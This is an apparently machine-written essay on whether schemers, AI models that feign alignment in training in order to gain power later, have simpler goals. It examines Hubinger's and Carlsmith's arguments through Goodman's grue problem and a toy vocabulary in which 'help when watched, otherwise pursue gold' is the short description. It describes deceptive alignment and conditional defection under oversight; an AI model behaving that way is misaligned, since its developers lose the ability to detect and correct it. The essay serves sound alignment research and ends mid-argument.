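# Are Schemers' Goals Simpler? Simplicity, Language and the Goals of Neural Networks

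## What does the claim that schemers have simpler goals say?

In AI safety research, a schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for a goal of its own. The fear is that ordinary training could produce a schemer by accident, and that its developers would not notice because it tries to look like the system they wanted. One of several arguments for expecting this is that training favours simple models, and a schemer can have a simpler goal than a model that sincerely pursues what its developers intend.

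Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk transcript, gave the argument the form that later writers discuss. Joe Carlsmith (2023) restated it in his report *Scheming AIs* and questioned how strong it was. Both measure something's simplicity by the length of its description, which depends on the language used. A goal that takes one word in one vocabulary may take a paragraph in another. So it matters a good deal which language the argument uses, and whether its conclusion would hold in a different one.

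### How training works, and what it leaves open

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Big language models have roughly a trillion of them. To train a network, developers give it a batch of examples or tasks, score its output, and calculate how a small change to each parameter would have altered the score. They then shift every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeat the process a very large number of times with new batches. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where "stochastic" refers to the random sampling of each batch. Researchers call the score a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better.

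The score depends on what the network does, not on why it does it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered networks that have themselves become optimisers, meaning that they search for actions that serve some objective, and asked how that objective might differ from the loss that shaped the network. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger said that one of the paper's main distinctions is between the loss function that developers train on and the objective that the model ends up following internally, which he and his co-authors named the mesa-objective.

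Carlsmith reprints a toy example from the 2019 paper. Developers train a robot to go to place A, but its own long-run objective is to get to place B. If it heads for B during training, SGD will change its parameters until it heads for A. A robot that understands this will go to A in both of its training episodes and to B in the three episodes that follow, when SGD no longer updates its parameters. Such a robot must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must also have a goal that extends beyond the current episode (roughly, the period over which training pushes a model to do well). Finally, it must judge that behaving well now will help it or other AI systems gain power later.

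Such a robot would score as well as an honest one because it has worked out what the developers are scoring and supplies it for the time being. The honest robot pursues the same thing because it cares about the developers' goal. Hubinger borrows a comparison from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge business and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates are saints, who want to help, and some are sycophants, who want to satisfy the letter of the child's instructions. Others are schemers, who want control of the business for their own purposes, and a competent schemer interviews as well as a saint.

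Hubinger assumes very demanding training. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a gold coin that always lay at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin exposes that mistake. Hubinger supposes that with enough such variations, only models that fully understand what the developers want will still do well. Schemers understand this as fully as any other model, so they would do as well in training as models that share the developers' goals.

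In practice the scores may not be exactly equal. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that if a flawed reward signal sometimes gives more reward for disobeying instructions, a model with the intended motivation will score below one that simply pursues reward. Schemers also spend effort working out when to strike, which could reduce their reward. The simplicity argument leaves out both complications and is about what happens when the scores are equal.

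What happens then depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes training produce one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Hubinger's illustration, also from Cotra, is a network that learns to tell blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. Colour and shape are equally good guides in training. Swapping the colours afterwards shows which one the network was using, and Hubinger says it is always colour. A reader of the talk objected that results in this area depend heavily on how researchers prepare the images, because networks learn texture when the training pictures are small random crops, and shape when the crops leave more of the image intact. Hubinger answered that the data and the bias both matter and that neither alone determines what a network learns. That seems right, and Hubinger himself says that researchers only partly understand the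 inductive bias of SGD.

### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger considers two ways inductive bias could work. In the first, the outcome depends heavily on the path training takes, and he has a separate argument for that case about which changes SGD would make first. His simplicity argument applies to the second, in which similar training runs converge on much the same solution whatever happened early on. Which solution they reach then depends on the properties of the finished algorithm, and he thinks two of these matter, its simplicity and its speed. He counts the algorithm that the weights implement as simpler if it takes less code to write down.

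He then compares three kinds of model, using an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. In the analogy, God wants humans to follow the Bible, and Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal all follow it to the letter, but for different reasons. Jesus has the same values as God. Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says. Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he fears hell. Hubinger calls the corresponding models internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned, and the last of these are the schemers.

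To compare their lengths, Hubinger divides a model into three parts. The world model holds what the model knows about how things work. The optimisation procedure is the machinery that finds ways to reach a goal, given that knowledge. The objective is the goal itself. If L stands for length in bits, then

L(model) ≈ L(world model) + L(optimisation procedure) + L(objective).

Hubinger takes the world model to be essentially the same in all three classes, because every model that does well in demanding training has to understand the world. He treats the optimisation procedure in the same way, because every such model also has to be good at getting things done. These two terms cancel when he compares one class with another, leaving only the objective. He offers this division as a concrete picture whose conclusions he expects to generalise, and does not claim that real networks have such cleanly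 separated parts.

Next he looks at only the shortest objective in each class. This shortcut makes sense if training is steeply biased toward shorter models. Suppose each additional bit of length halves the chance that training lands on a model. Then a model ten bits longer than its rival is about a thousand times less likely, and the shortest members of a class account for much of its total probability, unless the slightly longer ones are extremely numerous. (Adding up all the members leads instead to the counting argument, which has its own critics.) Carlsmith reads Hubinger as assuming roughly this kind of bias, but doesn't take it for granted himself.

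The three classes of model differ in how long their shortest objective must be. An internally aligned model's objective has to contain the whole of the intended goal, so it is at least as complex as that goal. A corrigibly aligned model's objective can be shorter, because it needs only a rule that always leads the model to the right thing, as a duckling might follow the rule "my mother is the first thing I see". But a duckling raised by humans will follow the wrong creature, and each fix makes the rule longer. Hubinger expects the length of a rule that works everywhere in training to increase with the complexity of what the developers want. A schemer's objective needs neither the intended goal nor a rule for finding it. It can be paperclips, stamps or gold coins, "whatever the simplest objective is that cares about the long term".

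The core of the argument is therefore that honest models get longer as the intended goal gets more complicated, while the schemer's length stays, in Hubinger's words, "essentially fixed". Once the goal is complicated enough, the schemer is shorter. The argument doesn't apply to goals simpler than that, and Hubinger accepts this. His main reason for guessing that language models trained only to predict text will not become schemers is that prediction is such a simple objective. He also leaves open whether the gap in length is ten bits or ten thousand, and he thinks the difference matters a lot for what developers would have to do about it.

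Hubinger argued that a schemer's extra reasoning adds to its running time rather than to the length of its program. He was answering an audience member who objected that schemers are more complicated, because a schemer has its own goal and must also reason about the training process and pretend to share the developers' goals. The stored program is the network's weights, and the reasoning happens in the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes each time it runs. A program of a few lines can compute a million digits of pi without containing them. Likewise, a schemer need not store the developers' wishes in its objective. It can store "gold coins" and use a world model that it needs anyway to work out, each time it acts, that doing what the developers want now will eventually get it gold coins.

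Schemers therefore lose on speed, as Hubinger acknowledges, but he takes little comfort from this. He cites a language-translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. He concludes that a strong preference for minimal computation produces poor models, and that developers looking for better ones will gradually abandon it.

The reply about running time is sound if the cancelling step holds, but there are two reasons to doubt that step. First, Carlsmith suggests that reasoning about when to defect could take up additional parameters, in which case the schemer's optimisation procedure is longer than the honest model's and the terms do not cancel. A commenter on Hubinger's talk raised the second doubt. A schemer must already have a full account of the developers' goal in its world model to imitate an honest model. An honest model with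 the same world model has the same account, so its objective could refer to that account instead of copying it, and might then be about as short as the schemer's. Hubinger's corrigible class allows such references, although he expects that getting the reference exactly right will add a lot of length. The amount it would add in a real network determines how large the schemer's advantage can get.

### Carlsmith's four classes

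Carlsmith keeps the outline of the argument but sorts models by their goals instead of by whether they are internally or corrigibly aligned. He drops that distinction because he cannot see a clear difference between representing a goal directly and pointing to it in one's world model. Hubinger told him that the internally aligned case is mostly for teaching, and that he expects real goals to be pointers more or less always. Suppose that training rewards a model for getting gold coins during the episode.

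- A training saint pursues the specified goal, which is whatever the training process rewards. It wants gold coins on the episode. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who just tries to make the kind of widget that the company happens to rate highly.
- A model with a misgeneralised goal pursues something that merely coincided with the specified goal in training. If coins were the only gold things around, it may have learned to want gold things in general. Put it in a room with gold cupcakes that are easier to reach, and it will go for the cupcakes. This engineer has a slightly different widget in mind, one close enough to get good reviews.
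- A seeker of reward on the episode wants the high score itself, like an engineer who lives for good performance reviews.
- A schemer goes after reward too, but only as a means to power later on. What it finally wants could be almost anything: paperclips over all time, staples, happiness. Its counterpart is an engineer who wants good reviews in order to rise in the company and then use the position for ends of his own.

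Hubinger compares schemers with models that are aligned in different ways. Carlsmith's longer list includes saints, misgeneralisers and reward-seekers, which can all be misaligned, so simplicity makes scheming the most likely outcome only if a schemer is simpler than the simplest of these. Carlsmith also separates the specified goal, which training rewards, from the intended goal, which the developers want training to instil. The two match only if the developers reward exactly what they intend. The specified goal might be as simple as "get gold coins on the episode", in which case it is hard to see why a schemer should be much simpler. Discussions of scheming tend to assume a goal more like "act in accordance with human values", which sounds complicated.

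Carlsmith also gives a slightly different basis for the schemer's supposed advantage. A wide variety of goals can motivate scheming, so SGD can settle on a very simple one, whereas the other classes allow few goals. That is plausible, but the schemers' goals do not include the others as special cases, so they will usually but not always include one that is shorter than a given goal from another class.

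Carlsmith also separates two ways simplicity could influence training. A model that stores its goal in fewer parameters has more of them free for other work, and may earn more reward as a result. Or SGD may have an inductive bias toward simple models, beyond any effect simplicity has on reward. Carlsmith finds the first explanation more compelling, while Hubinger relies on the second in his talk.

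### Three things "simple" could mean

Carlsmith complains that this debate is often vague about the kind of simplicity it has in mind, and he tells several kinds apart.

Hubinger's notion of re-writing simplicity measures how long a network's algorithm would be if a programmer re-wrote it as ordinary code. A network with billions of parameters that only sorts lists is simple in this sense, because a sorting program in Python takes a few lines. The notion is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen universal machine (a computer that can imitate any other). Carlsmith notes that re-writing simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine. People often ignore this choice because it changes the result only by a constant. Carlsmith is unsure when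 such constants matter, and he suspects that some people who ignore them are tacitly assuming what he calls simplicity realism, the view that simplicity is an objective property that different languages measure imperfectly.

Parameter simplicity is measured by how many of its own parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm, so it doesn't depend on how a programmer would write the algorithm. If one network uses a thousand parameters to encode a goal and another uses a million to encode a different goal, the first goal is simpler in this sense, regardless of how either would look in Python. Carlsmith prefers this notion because it removes an arbitrary choice and because parameters are a resource that SGD has to use sparingly. He admits that it is hazier, and he does not say how to count the parameters. Hubinger, however, uses the smallest number of parameters that can fit the data as evidence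 about speed. A small parameter count therefore stands for speed in his talk and for simplicity in Carlsmith's report, even though both expect schemers to do badly on speed and well on simplicity. The two counts are easy to confuse, but Hubinger's covers a whole network, while Carlsmith's covers only the share that a single algorithm takes up.

Trivial simplicity is the use of "simple" to mean only "probable beforehand". If a murderer is equally likely to be any of a town's thousand people, "the murderer is a man" has a prior probability of about one half, so one bit of evidence, which halves the possibilities, is enough to establish it. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is much less probable beforehand and needs more bits. One can call the first hypothesis simpler, but then "simpler hypotheses are more probable" is true merely by definition. Carlsmith thinks that some people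 who call schemers' goals simple mean only that there are a great many of them, which is the same as the counting argument.

Which motives simplicity favours depends on what one measures. Mallen and Shlegeris count the parameters needed for everything in the network that goes into a motivation, and they remark that earlier discussions usually meant the goal in isolation. On their version, simplicity may favour both schemers and reward-seekers over a patchwork of narrow motives, because one general motive can produce high-scoring behaviour everywhere with fewer parameters. It gives schemers no clear edge over reward-seekers, and an argument for that edge would have to compare the goals by themselves.

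### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument looks like this. The words in italics are absent from the usual statements of it.

1. Schemers and models that pursue the intended goal can score equally well in training, so the inductive bias of SGD decides between them.
2. That bias favours models whose descriptions are short *in some language*.
3. The length of a model's description *in that language* is roughly the length of its world model plus the length of its optimisation procedure plus the length of its objective.
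4. The world model and the optimisation procedure are equally long in both kinds of model.
5. The objective of a model that pursues the intended goal gets longer *in that language* as the intended goal gets more complex.
6. A schemer can have any long-term objective, and the shortest of these is short *in that language* however complex the intended goal may be.
7. So if the intended goal is complex enough, the shortest schemer is shorter than the shortest model that pursues the intended goal, and training will tend to produce a schemer.

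The conclusion follows only if the premises all measure simplicity in the same language, and it is far from obvious that they do. Premise 2 needs a language in which a short description goes with being the sort of network that SGD actually finds. Experiments on networks have to settle which language that is, if there is one. Premises 5 and 6 rest on judgements about English, or about the concepts that English has words for. "Stamps over the long term" seems short to an English speaker, and a full statement of what developers want from an AI system seems very long. Premise 7 follows only if goals that are short in English are also short in whatever language describes the bias of SGD. Hubinger speaks of the length of code but names no programming language. Carlsmith proposes the network's own parameters, which are at least part of the network, but nobody can tell from a parameter count that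 a goal about stamps is simpler than a goal about honesty.

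## What does Goodman's grue show about simplicity?

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an example about emeralds to show how much simplicity depends on vocabulary. His subject was induction, or inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The example uses two made-up colour words, and philosophers still disagree about how to solve the problem it raises.

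### Grue and bleen

Pick some moment in the future and call it t. Goodman's two words then work like this.

- A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

An object can be grue without changing colour. A green emerald that a jeweller examines today is grue even if it stays green for ever, while one that nobody examines until after t is bleen.

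Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Because t has not arrived yet, they are all grue too. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well. They differ on emeralds dug up after t, which are green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second. Everyone expects these to be green, and Goodman wanted to know why, given that the evidence is the same.

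The tempting answer is that the green hypothesis is simpler, since "grue" is a clumsy compound of two colours and a date. But a person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could make the same complaint about "green". The four possible cases look like this:

| Does anyone examine it before t? | In English | In the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | green | grue |
| Yes | blue | bleen |
| No | green | bleen |
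| No | blue | grue |

Going from the English column to the last column gives Goodman's definitions. Going the other way gives these:

- A thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen.
- A thing is blue if someone examines it before t and it is bleen, or if nobody examines it before t and it is grue.

These definitions have the same form as the first pair, with the colour words exchanged. To see why, let c be 0 for green things and 1 for blue ones, let e be 0 for things examined before t and 1 for the rest, and let g be 0 for grue things and 1 for bleen ones. Then g = c + e, if 1 + 1 counts as 0. Adding e to both sides gives g + e = c, because e + e is always 0. So adding e turns green and blue into grue and bleen, and adding e again turns them back.

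Whether a word mentions a time depends on which words one starts from. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed limiting induction to purely qualitative words, whose meaning involves no particular time or place. "Green" passes that test for an English speaker and "grue" fails it, but someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" needs a date to define "green". So passing the test is no reason to start from one set of words rather than the other.

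The two words still differ in practice, because someone who picks up a stone without knowing when it was first examined can see that it is green but cannot tell whether it is grue. This difference depends on human eyesight and is not part of the definitions. Several replies to Goodman build on facts like this.

### What follows from the symmetry

If we choose between hypotheses only by the form of the sentences that state them, such as how many words or clauses they have, the same observations can lead us to incompatible predictions. Given reports in English of green emeralds, we would choose "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are green if someone examines them before t, and blue otherwise". If we translate the reports into the other language, they are just as true and have the same form, but we would choose "all emeralds are grue" over "all emeralds are grue if someone examines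 them before t, and bleen otherwise". That would commit us to predicting that emeralds nobody examines before t are blue, when the English reports led us to predict that they are green.

So syntactic simplicity, which depends only on the form of a sentence, cannot rank hypotheses until someone chooses a vocabulary, and the ranking is only as good as that choice.

Some vocabularies may still be better than others. The symmetry holds only between two pairs of definitions, and facts about eyes, instruments or emeralds might give a reason to prefer one pair. Goodman never doubted that people should expect green emeralds. He called words that are fit for prediction "projectible", and asked what makes "green" projectible when "grue" is not. If someone has a good reason to use a particular vocabulary, the shortness of a description in it may matter a great deal.

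Goodman's point therefore leaves a gap in Hubinger's argument about schemers but does not refute it.

### Writing any theory in one symbol

Luigi Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, generalizes the problem beyond emeralds. He starts from Einstein's remark that science tries to deduce the greatest number of facts from the smallest number of hypotheses, and asks how to count hypotheses. A theorist can always invent a symbol, Ξ, that stands for everything the theory claims, and then write the whole theory as one very short hypothesis, Ξ = 0.

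Richard Feynman gave a recipe for this in his physics lectures. Take each law and move everything to one side of the equation, so that F = ma becomes F − ma = 0. Do the same for every other law, then square all the left-hand sides and add them up:

Ξ = (F − ma)² + (the second law)² + (the third law)² + …

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so Ξ = 0 states all the laws at once. The same method works equally well for an absurd theory, such as one in which gravity reverses on a set future date.

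The length of Ξ's definition depends on which words are basic, so it can't show that Ξ is complex in every language. The definition is enormously long in our vocabulary, where the definition of "grue" is long too, but someone who has Ξ as a basic word does not need to define it. As Scorzato puts it, for every crazy theory that agrees with the data there is a grue language that makes it look simple or natural.

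Collecting more data does not remove the problem, because infinitely many theories fit any finite set of observations. Scorzato points out that scientists face a version of this problem all the time. A researcher can defend almost any theory against a conflicting result by supposing that the equipment was faulty that day, and can check only a tiny fraction of such suppositions.

He also argues that successful predictions alone cannot separate good theories from crazy ones. Suppose scientists accepted a theory whenever the probability that its success was luck fell below some cut-off. No single cut-off would work, because it would have to be far below one in ten billion to exclude every crazy theory that happens to guess a few unlikely events, but at least one in three to admit many choices that scientists rightly make in fields where striking predictions are rare.

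### Appeals to history and to biology

All the main replies to Goodman use a fact outside language to justify favoring some vocabularies over others. They differ in what kind of fact they use, and anyone who calls a neural network's goal simple also has to choose which kind to rely on.

Goodman's own answer appealed to how the words had been used. People have made many predictions with "green" and practically none with "grue", so "green" is, in his term, better entrenched. His rule applies to hypotheses that have some supporting cases, no known counterexamples and some cases still to check. When two such hypotheses conflict, the rule favours the one with the better entrenched predicate, unless that hypothesis also conflicts with one whose predicates are even better entrenched.

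Goodman attributed entrenchment to the class of things a word picks out, so that his theory would not merely favour familiar words. A new synonym for "green" is therefore as well entrenched as "green" itself. A new predicate can also inherit entrenchment from related ones. For example, someone who has opened many bags of marbles and found each bag uniform in colour can infer the colour of the marbles in a new bag from a single marble, although nobody has ever made a prediction about that bag.

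Scorzato objects that nobody knows how to do the counting. People combined past hypotheses with different background assumptions, so it is unclear when one of them is the same as a hypothesis today. It is also unclear whether an experiment repeated thousands of times a day at home should count as much as one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. Even when the rule gives a clear answer, he thinks the answer can be wrong, because the rule would favour an old theory with many ad hoc corrections over a new one that is simple and accurate.

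The counting problems might have a technical solution. A more basic worry is that if a community's past had entrenched "grue", its members should expect blue emeralds under Goodman's rule. Goodman could accept this, because he wanted to describe which predictions people treat as legitimate and had given up on guaranteeing that they would come true. But then a history of use explains a habit without showing that it will keep working. A network also has a history, in the concepts it has already relied on during training, and knowing its habits could be exactly what we need to forecast what training will do next.

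In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. Quine argued that induction relies on a sense of similarity. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than two grue ones do if only one of the grue pair is green. People are born with some such sense, since they could never learn a first word without it. Quine says that so far as this sense fits the regularities of nature, it is presumably a product of natural selection, because creatures that grouped things badly tended to die before they had offspring (passage reproduced in a blog post, Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012).

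But natural selection can only have acted on the past. If t is still in the future, a creature that grouped things by grue would have made the same successful guesses as one that grouped them by green, and left as many descendants. The two might still differ in how much machinery they need, because an animal that sorts by green needs only an eye, while one that sorts by grue must also track the date and remember when it first saw each thing. That seems a good reason to expect animals to see green, but it concerns what is easy to build and doesn't show that green is a more natural category than grue. The parallel for networks would be that the way they are built makes some distinctions easier to learn than others.

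Quine thought that our inborn groupings do not always match nature's. He wrote, "Colour is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles," and according to *Simple Colours* (2009), most philosophers would agree with at least the second half. Quine also thought that people's standards of similarity change as they grow up and that science eventually replaces them with standards drawn from its own theories.

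This privileges the kinds that science discovers instead of inborn kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural if it matches a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. Scorzato doubts that this helps, because it is hard to say why the concept of a quark is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that it appears in our best physics. If that is the reason, scientists cannot also use naturalness to decide which theories to prefer.

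Ian Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, goes further and denies that there is any useful class of natural kinds. He sides with Goodman, who preferred to speak of relevant kinds. Hacking argues that problems like induction arise just as much for musical works, psychological experiments and types of machinery. He also objects that "natural" suggests an absolute priority, which these groupings lack because they are habitual, traditional or devised for a new purpose. On this view, one can ask whether a vocabulary suits a given purpose, but not whether it is the right one for every purpose.

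### Appeals to the structure of reality

David Lewis wanted more than relevance to a purpose. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he treats properties as classes of actual and merely possible things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that, on this view, any set of such things has a corresponding property, that of belonging to the set. Grue therefore exists just as much as green does, and so do countless properties that nobody will ever name.

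Lewis also claims that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. He calls the most natural properties perfectly natural. One can then measure how natural any other property is by how long a definition it needs in terms of those, which gives description length an objective starting point.

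Lewis had met the Ξ = 0 trick in his work on laws of nature. He held that the laws belong to whichever system of truths best combines simplicity with strength. He noticed that, for any system, one could invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the system holds, and then write the system as "everything is F". To block this, he required a system's basic words to stand for perfectly natural properties.

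He also applied naturalness to desires. He thought an interpreter should credit people with wanting a long life, rather than with wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. Both desires might fit everything a person has done so far.

Nobody has a list of the perfectly natural properties. Lewis looked to physics to find them, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, we should not hope to list them until physics has a final theory. Yet people were good at predicting the colour of emeralds long before they knew any physics. Alexander Pruss (2021) adds that greenness is itself a messy property by Lewis's standard. He suggests measuring complexity from the properties that are natural for us, meaning those we can observe directly, though he allows that more developed sciences need more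 than this. Green is much simpler than grue by that measure, but it replaces Lewis's objective starting point with one that depends on the observer.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept natural properties. Dorr and Hawthorne report that some have embraced the idea enthusiastically, while others consider it a serious step backward. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes a way to rebuild Lewis's main accounts, including his account of laws, without perfectly natural properties.

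Even if Lewis is right that reality has a privileged vocabulary, SGD would favour natural properties over unnatural ones only if naturalness affected the score or how easily a network could represent a property. Lewis's metaphysics does not show that it affects either.

### Appeals to geometry and to measurement

In 1990, the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed representing things as points in a conceptual space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness. On his account, a natural property corresponds to a convex region of the space, one that contains every point lying between any two of its points.

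Stones can be plotted in a space with two dimensions, the wavelength of the light they reflect and the date when someone first examines them. Green covers the same band of wavelengths at every date, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Grue covers the green band up to t and the blue band afterwards. A stone that reflects light at 540 nanometres (green) and is first examined a year before t is grue, and so is a stone at 460 nanometres (blue) first examined nine years after t. A quarter of the way along the straight line from the first to the second is a stone at 520 nanometres, first examined a year and a half after t. That stone is green, so it is bleen, not grue. The line leaves the grue region, so grue is not convex.

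This account of what is odd about grue is attractive, but it depends on the choice of axes. If one relabels the colour axis to run from grue to bleen, grue becomes the plain band and green becomes the region that jumps at t. Gärdenfors therefore needs a reason to prefer the original axes, and he takes it from the psychology of perception.

Scorzato thinks convexity is too strong a test because science relies on things that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and for these the choice of axes and distances is too arbitrary to settle anything. Scorzato also thinks the test is too weak, because one can build an absurd theory entirely from convex properties by combining a crude general rule with a long list of exceptions. Hernández-Conde argued in 2017 that natural concepts need not be convex at all, and Gärdenfors replied in 2019 that the supposed counterexample fails.

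Scorzato's own solution keeps convexity only as a requirement on direct measurements. A single direct measurement must give a central value and a convex error box, the range within which the true value may lie. For example, a thermometer may show 20 ± 1 °C. A single direct reading cannot sensibly be "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C", though a calculation from several readings could give such a result.

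Suppose someone measures the colour of a newly found emerald at almost exactly t, with a small uncertainty about both the wavelength and the time. The result is one small error box in terms of green and blue, but in terms of grue and bleen the box splits, with the part before t at grue, the part after t at bleen, and a gap between them. By Scorzato's requirement, this was therefore not a direct measurement of grue. It could still be called direct if a single large box were drawn around both pieces, but it would then be less precise than the measurement in terms of green and blue.

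Even long after t, nobody can sort a heap of green emeralds into grue and bleen without a record of when each was first seen. Scorzato concludes that grue can be measured with a colour detector and a clock, but only indirectly.

He then uses this to define a kind of simplicity that does not depend on language. A model M has a set of assumptions P(M), which must include everything needed to derive its results and a list of the quantities it takes to be directly measurable, each with its precision. Its complexity is

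C(M) = the minimum of length[P(M′)] over every M′ equivalent to M.

Scorzato looks for the shortest formulation of a model in any language. Without some restriction, the answer would always be Ξ = 0, so he counts two formulations as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. If a physicist replaces the metre with the length of her own foot, the equations stay the same but the measurements become less precise, so the new formulation is not equivalent to the old one. Ξ = 0 fails for the same reason. No instrument measures Ξ directly, with an error bar, and adding the assumptions that connect Ξ to real instruments makes the formulation long again.

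His liveliest example is a German joke that the city of Bielefeld does not exist. In the joke, anyone who claims to have been there is part of the conspiracy or a victim of it. A believer has to assume that people seldom lie to surveys, except when they say they have lived in Bielefeld. The believer can hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except people who say they have lived there, and then saying that Ξ-people seldom lie. But then every survey, whatever its subject, has to record whether each person ever lived in Bielefeld, and existing surveys do not. The short version of the theory is less accurate than the long one because the data to support it are missing.

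I don't think this argument refutes Goodman by logic alone, because a speaker of the other language can repeat it with the words swapped.

If her instruments measure grue directly and precisely, her error box is in one piece, and it splits when she translates her result into green and blue. But nobody can build such an instrument without putting a clock in it, and this breaks the tie between the two languages. Scorzato acknowledges that a model's list of directly measurable quantities is one of its assumptions, and that scientists can test it only together with the rest of the model.

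This reply is still stronger than the others, because anyone who doubts the asymmetry can try to build the instrument. But it makes the privileged vocabulary depend on who is measuring. A network "measures" the world only through its inputs, and what a person with a colour detector can measure directly may not be directly measurable for a system that reads text.

Scorzato offers his definition only as a description of how scientists rule out bad models, to be judged by whether it matches their settled verdicts. He declines to argue that simpler models are more likely to succeed in future. His definition also applies to models that can be more or less accurate. A goal makes no predictions, so a bad choice of words cannot make it less accurate, and the feature that disqualifies Ξ = 0 as a theory does not obviously disqualify a one-word name for a very complicated goal.

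## Can a change of vocabulary make the schemer's goal the complex one?

Giving a complicated goal a one-word name is enough to reverse the comparison in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, as a made-up example with small numbers shows.

### Two small languages

Language A has eight words: "gold", "stamps", "forever", "today", "assist", "people", "honestly" and "safely". Each word takes 3 bits, because three bits can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 words. The schemer's goal, "gold forever", has two words and so takes 6 bits. The intended goal, "assist people honestly, safely", has four words and takes 12 bits.

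Suppose, as before, that each extra bit halves the probability, which makes it proportional to 2⁻ᴸ for a goal of length L. The odds in favour of the schemer's goal are then

2⁻⁶ ÷ 2⁻¹² = 2⁶ = 64 to 1.

Both models score equally well in training, so the scores leave these odds as they are.

Language B replaces "stamps" with "help", which means exactly what "assist people honestly, safely" means in Language A. It still has eight words of 3 bits each. "Gold forever" still takes 6 bits, but the intended goal now takes only 3, so the odds are 2⁻³ ÷ 2⁻⁶, or 8 to 1, in favour of the intended goal. The two models and their behaviour are unchanged. A more complicated intended goal would need a longer phrase in Language A, but its length in Language B stays fixed at 3 bits as long as "help" covers the extra requirements.

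Language B's count leaves out the definition of "help". Adding that definition's 12 bits to the 3 bits for using the word brings the intended goal to 15 bits, which makes the schemer's goal the simpler one again. But "gold" also needs a definition for anyone who doesn't know the word, and Language A's count leaves that out. We could count all the definitions in both languages, but we would have to write them in a third language, and the same question would arise about which words that language has.

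### Words that switch when nobody is watching

This example is weaker than Goodman's, because "help" just abbreviates a phrase, whereas someone can take either "green" or "grue" as basic and define the other from it. An exact analogue needs two words that depend on whether the developers are watching.

Suppose a model can either help or go after gold. The ordinary vocabulary has the words "help" and "gold", and the word "else" for combining them. "X else Y" means X if the developers are watching and Y otherwise. The swapped vocabulary keeps "else" but replaces "help" and "gold" with "helg" and "golp". "Helg" means help if watched and gold otherwise, and "golp" means gold if watched and help otherwise. Every word again takes 3 bits.

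| What the model does | Ordinary vocabulary | Swapped vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Always helps | help (3 bits) | helg else golp (9 bits) |
| Always goes after gold | gold (3 bits) | golp else helg (9 bits) |
| Helps if watched, otherwise goes after gold | help else gold (9 bits) | helg (3 bits) |
| Goes after gold if watched, otherwise helps | gold else help (9 bits) | golp (3 bits) |

In the first row, "helg else golp" amounts to steady helpfulness. The model follows "helg" when the developers are watching and "golp" when they aren't, and in each case that means helping. To a native speaker of the swapped vocabulary, steady helpfulness is therefore an odd compound that switches when the developers look away.

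Developers who watch everything that happens in training will see no difference between a model that always helps and a model that is helg. The ordinary vocabulary favours the model that always helps by 64 to 1, and the swapped vocabulary reverses that ratio.

### Goals, conduct and algorithms

Ordinary words favoured the schemer in Language A but favour the honest model in the table. This is because Language A described what the models want, while the table describes what they do.

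A schemer's goal resembles green, since the goal is gold whether or not the developers are watching. Its conduct resembles grue, because the schemer helps when it is watched and goes after gold when it isn't. An honest model's goal and conduct are both uniform. Two people who speak the same English can therefore disagree about which model is simpler without either being mistaken, because one is comparing goals and the other is comparing conduct.

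A third possibility is to compare whole algorithms, meaning everything that turns a model's inputs into actions. This seems closest to what matters for training, since SGD adjusts parameters, which encode the whole algorithm. Goals are only one part of the algorithm, and Hubinger compares them alone because he assumes that the other parts are equally long. Separate evidence indicates that networks favour functions that vary slowly with their inputs, but it concerns the networks' behaviour.

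Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, work out how these levels are related. They ask how to infer what a person wants from what the person does. They describe behavior as a policy π, which gives an action for every situation. They split what produces the policy into a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π.

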